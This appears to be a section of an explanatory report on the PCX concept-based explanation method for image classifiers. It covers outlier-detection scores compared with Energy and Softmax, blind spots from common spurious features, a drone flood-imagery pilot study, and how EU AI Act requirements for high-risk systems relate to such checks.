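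Dreyer and colleagues tested how well the likelihood detects pictures from foreign datasets, which are unrelated to the model's classes. For models trained on the bird dataset CUB-200, the foreign pictures showed scenes, places, textures and ImageNet objects other than birds. They compared PCX with three established methods:

- Softmax confidence: the probability that the model gives its predicted class.
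- Energy: a score based on the size of all the class scores $g_k$, calculated as $-\log \sum_k e^{g_k}$.
- Mahalanobis distance: the distance from the typical activations of a class, without using relevance.

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between class scores. With two classes, an image with scores of 8 and 4 gets a confidence of 98%, and so does an image with scores of 2 and −2. Their energies are −8.02 and −2.02, so the Energy method rates the second image as much more unusual.

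The table gives each method's average score over three networks and four foreign datasets, again on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Method | Bird models | CIFAR-10 models | ImageNet models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCX, likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |
| PCX, Euclidean distance | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| Softmax confidence | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |

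PCX was clearly best for the bird models and slightly behind Energy for the other two groups of models. Energy's average on birds was low mainly because it scored 70.8 on one network, EfficientNet. On the other two networks it scored 95.4 and 96.0, compared with 98.3 and 98.7 for PCX. For ImageNet, the test covered only the first 50 of the 1,000 classes, and PCX used one prototype per class.

A team that only wants to catch images unlike the training data could use Energy, which does not need a backward pass or prototypes. Unlike Energy, PCX also shows which concepts made a prediction unusual.

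A picture of a room is fairly easy to detect among pictures of birds. After deployment, the harder cases are pictures that look almost right, such as a skin lesion photographed with a new camera. In the tests described earlier, where the outliers were animals related to the model's classes, the likelihood scored only 71 to 83. Those scores are averages over many layers, so they are not directly comparable with the scores on foreign datasets, which used the last convolutional layer.

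### Why a familiar spurious feature raises no flag

The likelihood measures how familiar a prediction is, so it does not expose a spurious feature that was common in training. In the earlier example from Dreyer and colleagues, PCX failed to detect the blurry foreign picture that VGG-16 classified as a "Windsor tie" because relying on blur was typical for that class.

A common artefact can cause the software to flag the wrong predictions. In the earlier example, 95% of the images in a class had a watermark, so the clean images were the outliers. After deployment, the software could send correct predictions on clean images to a person for review and accept a mistaken prediction caused by the watermark.

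Work done before deployment can reduce this problem. The software can attach warnings to predictions near a prototype that relies on blur, as suggested earlier, and can use the bias score to flag images with a known artefact. Neither measure helps with a common spurious feature that the reviewers missed.

### PCX on drone images of a flood

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* applies PCX to two models intended for emergency response. One outlines flooded areas in drone images, and the other draws boxes around cars. The paper also discusses wildfires, but all its experiments use images of a flood in Germany's Ahr valley.

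The researchers trained the flood model on 1,321 images, and it classified 91% of pixels correctly in 244 validation images. They pre-trained the car detector on another drone dataset, then trained it on 435 images of the flood. It is much weaker, with an F1 score of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cars found.

For these models, the backward pass starts from the score of one detected car or one outlined area instead of a class score for the whole picture. The flood model also needed a new LRP rule, because some of its layers multiply a branch that carries the signal by a branch that controls how much of it passes through. The rule assigns all the relevance to the signal branch, since the signal that passes through already reflects the other branch's effect.

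The ten flood prototypes separated long, narrow floods from flooded plains and flooded streets. Two differed more from the average and probably represent atypical flood patterns. The four car prototypes were white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and the blurry cars mentioned earlier. The car vectors came from one of the detector's first layers, where units usually respond to simple features. This may be why three of the four groups differ by colour.

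The paper presents one flagged prediction in detail, a roof window that the detector mistook for a white car. A warning like this could stop a rescue team from searching for a car that isn't there. But the researchers do not report how many of the detector's mistakes PCX flagged, or how many correct detections it flagged. The detector makes many errors, with an F1 score of 0.57, and one example cannot show whether the warnings would save work or add to it.

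The researchers call their work a pilot study. They describe the method as nearly fast enough for real-time use on drones, but they give no processing times and report no test in a rescue operation. The original PCX experiments used public datasets and research models, so neither study shows whether the check would change a developer's decision to release a product.

### What the EU AI Act requires

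The EU's AI Act sets requirements for *high-risk* systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement. A melanoma classifier sold as a medical device would usually be high-risk, while an app that sorts holiday photographs would not.

As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) places medical devices in the second group and advises companies not to count on another postponement. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except for those intended for public authorities, which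 must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Act's provisions closest to this check are *Article 10*, *Article 13*, *Article 15* and *Annex IV*, as published in the European Commission's official online edition. The last column of the table lists ways the check might help a developer meet them.

| Provision | What the developer has to do | What the check could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10, data | Examine the data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and act on them; use data that reflect the setting of use | Artefacts in the training images, and a comparison with images from the site |
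| Article 13, instructions | Tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy or create risks | Named failures, such as lower melanoma scores beside a band-aid |
| Article 15, robustness | Make the system perform consistently and resist errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings as far as possible | Accuracy with and without the artefact |
| Annex IV, documentation | Describe the data, metrics and test procedures, and include dated and signed test reports | The record of the search, with the reviewers' names |

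None of these provisions requires prototypes, clusters of predictions or a search of the model's inner layers. Article 10 covers the data, which a developer could examine without looking at the model. Annex IV mentions outlier detection, but only as an example of data cleaning. The Act does not specify whether a spurious feature counts as a bias, though one that makes a classifier overlook cancer, such as a band-aid in the image, clearly affects health.

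The requirements on explanation are also general. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions need to describe technical means of explaining the output only "where applicable". PCX could be one such means, but a developer could choose another.

Searching for biases may require sensitive personal data, such as patients' ethnic origin. The Digital Omnibus permits the use of such data in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards, if other data would not be enough. A developer who relies on this exception must delete the sensitive data once the bias has been corrected, or earlier if the retention period ends. This could make it difficult to keep the affected images for later retests.

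Technical standards may eventually specify which tests to run. A system that meets the EU's *harmonised standards* is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by the time of the update. It covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and the others were still in development. If developers have no harmonised standard to apply, Annex IV requires them to describe their own solutions in detail, and that description could include a record of the check.

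The rules for medical devices may still change. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a separate proposal to move medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements apply only if a further legal act introduces them. The Digital Omnibus made this change for machinery but not for medical devices.
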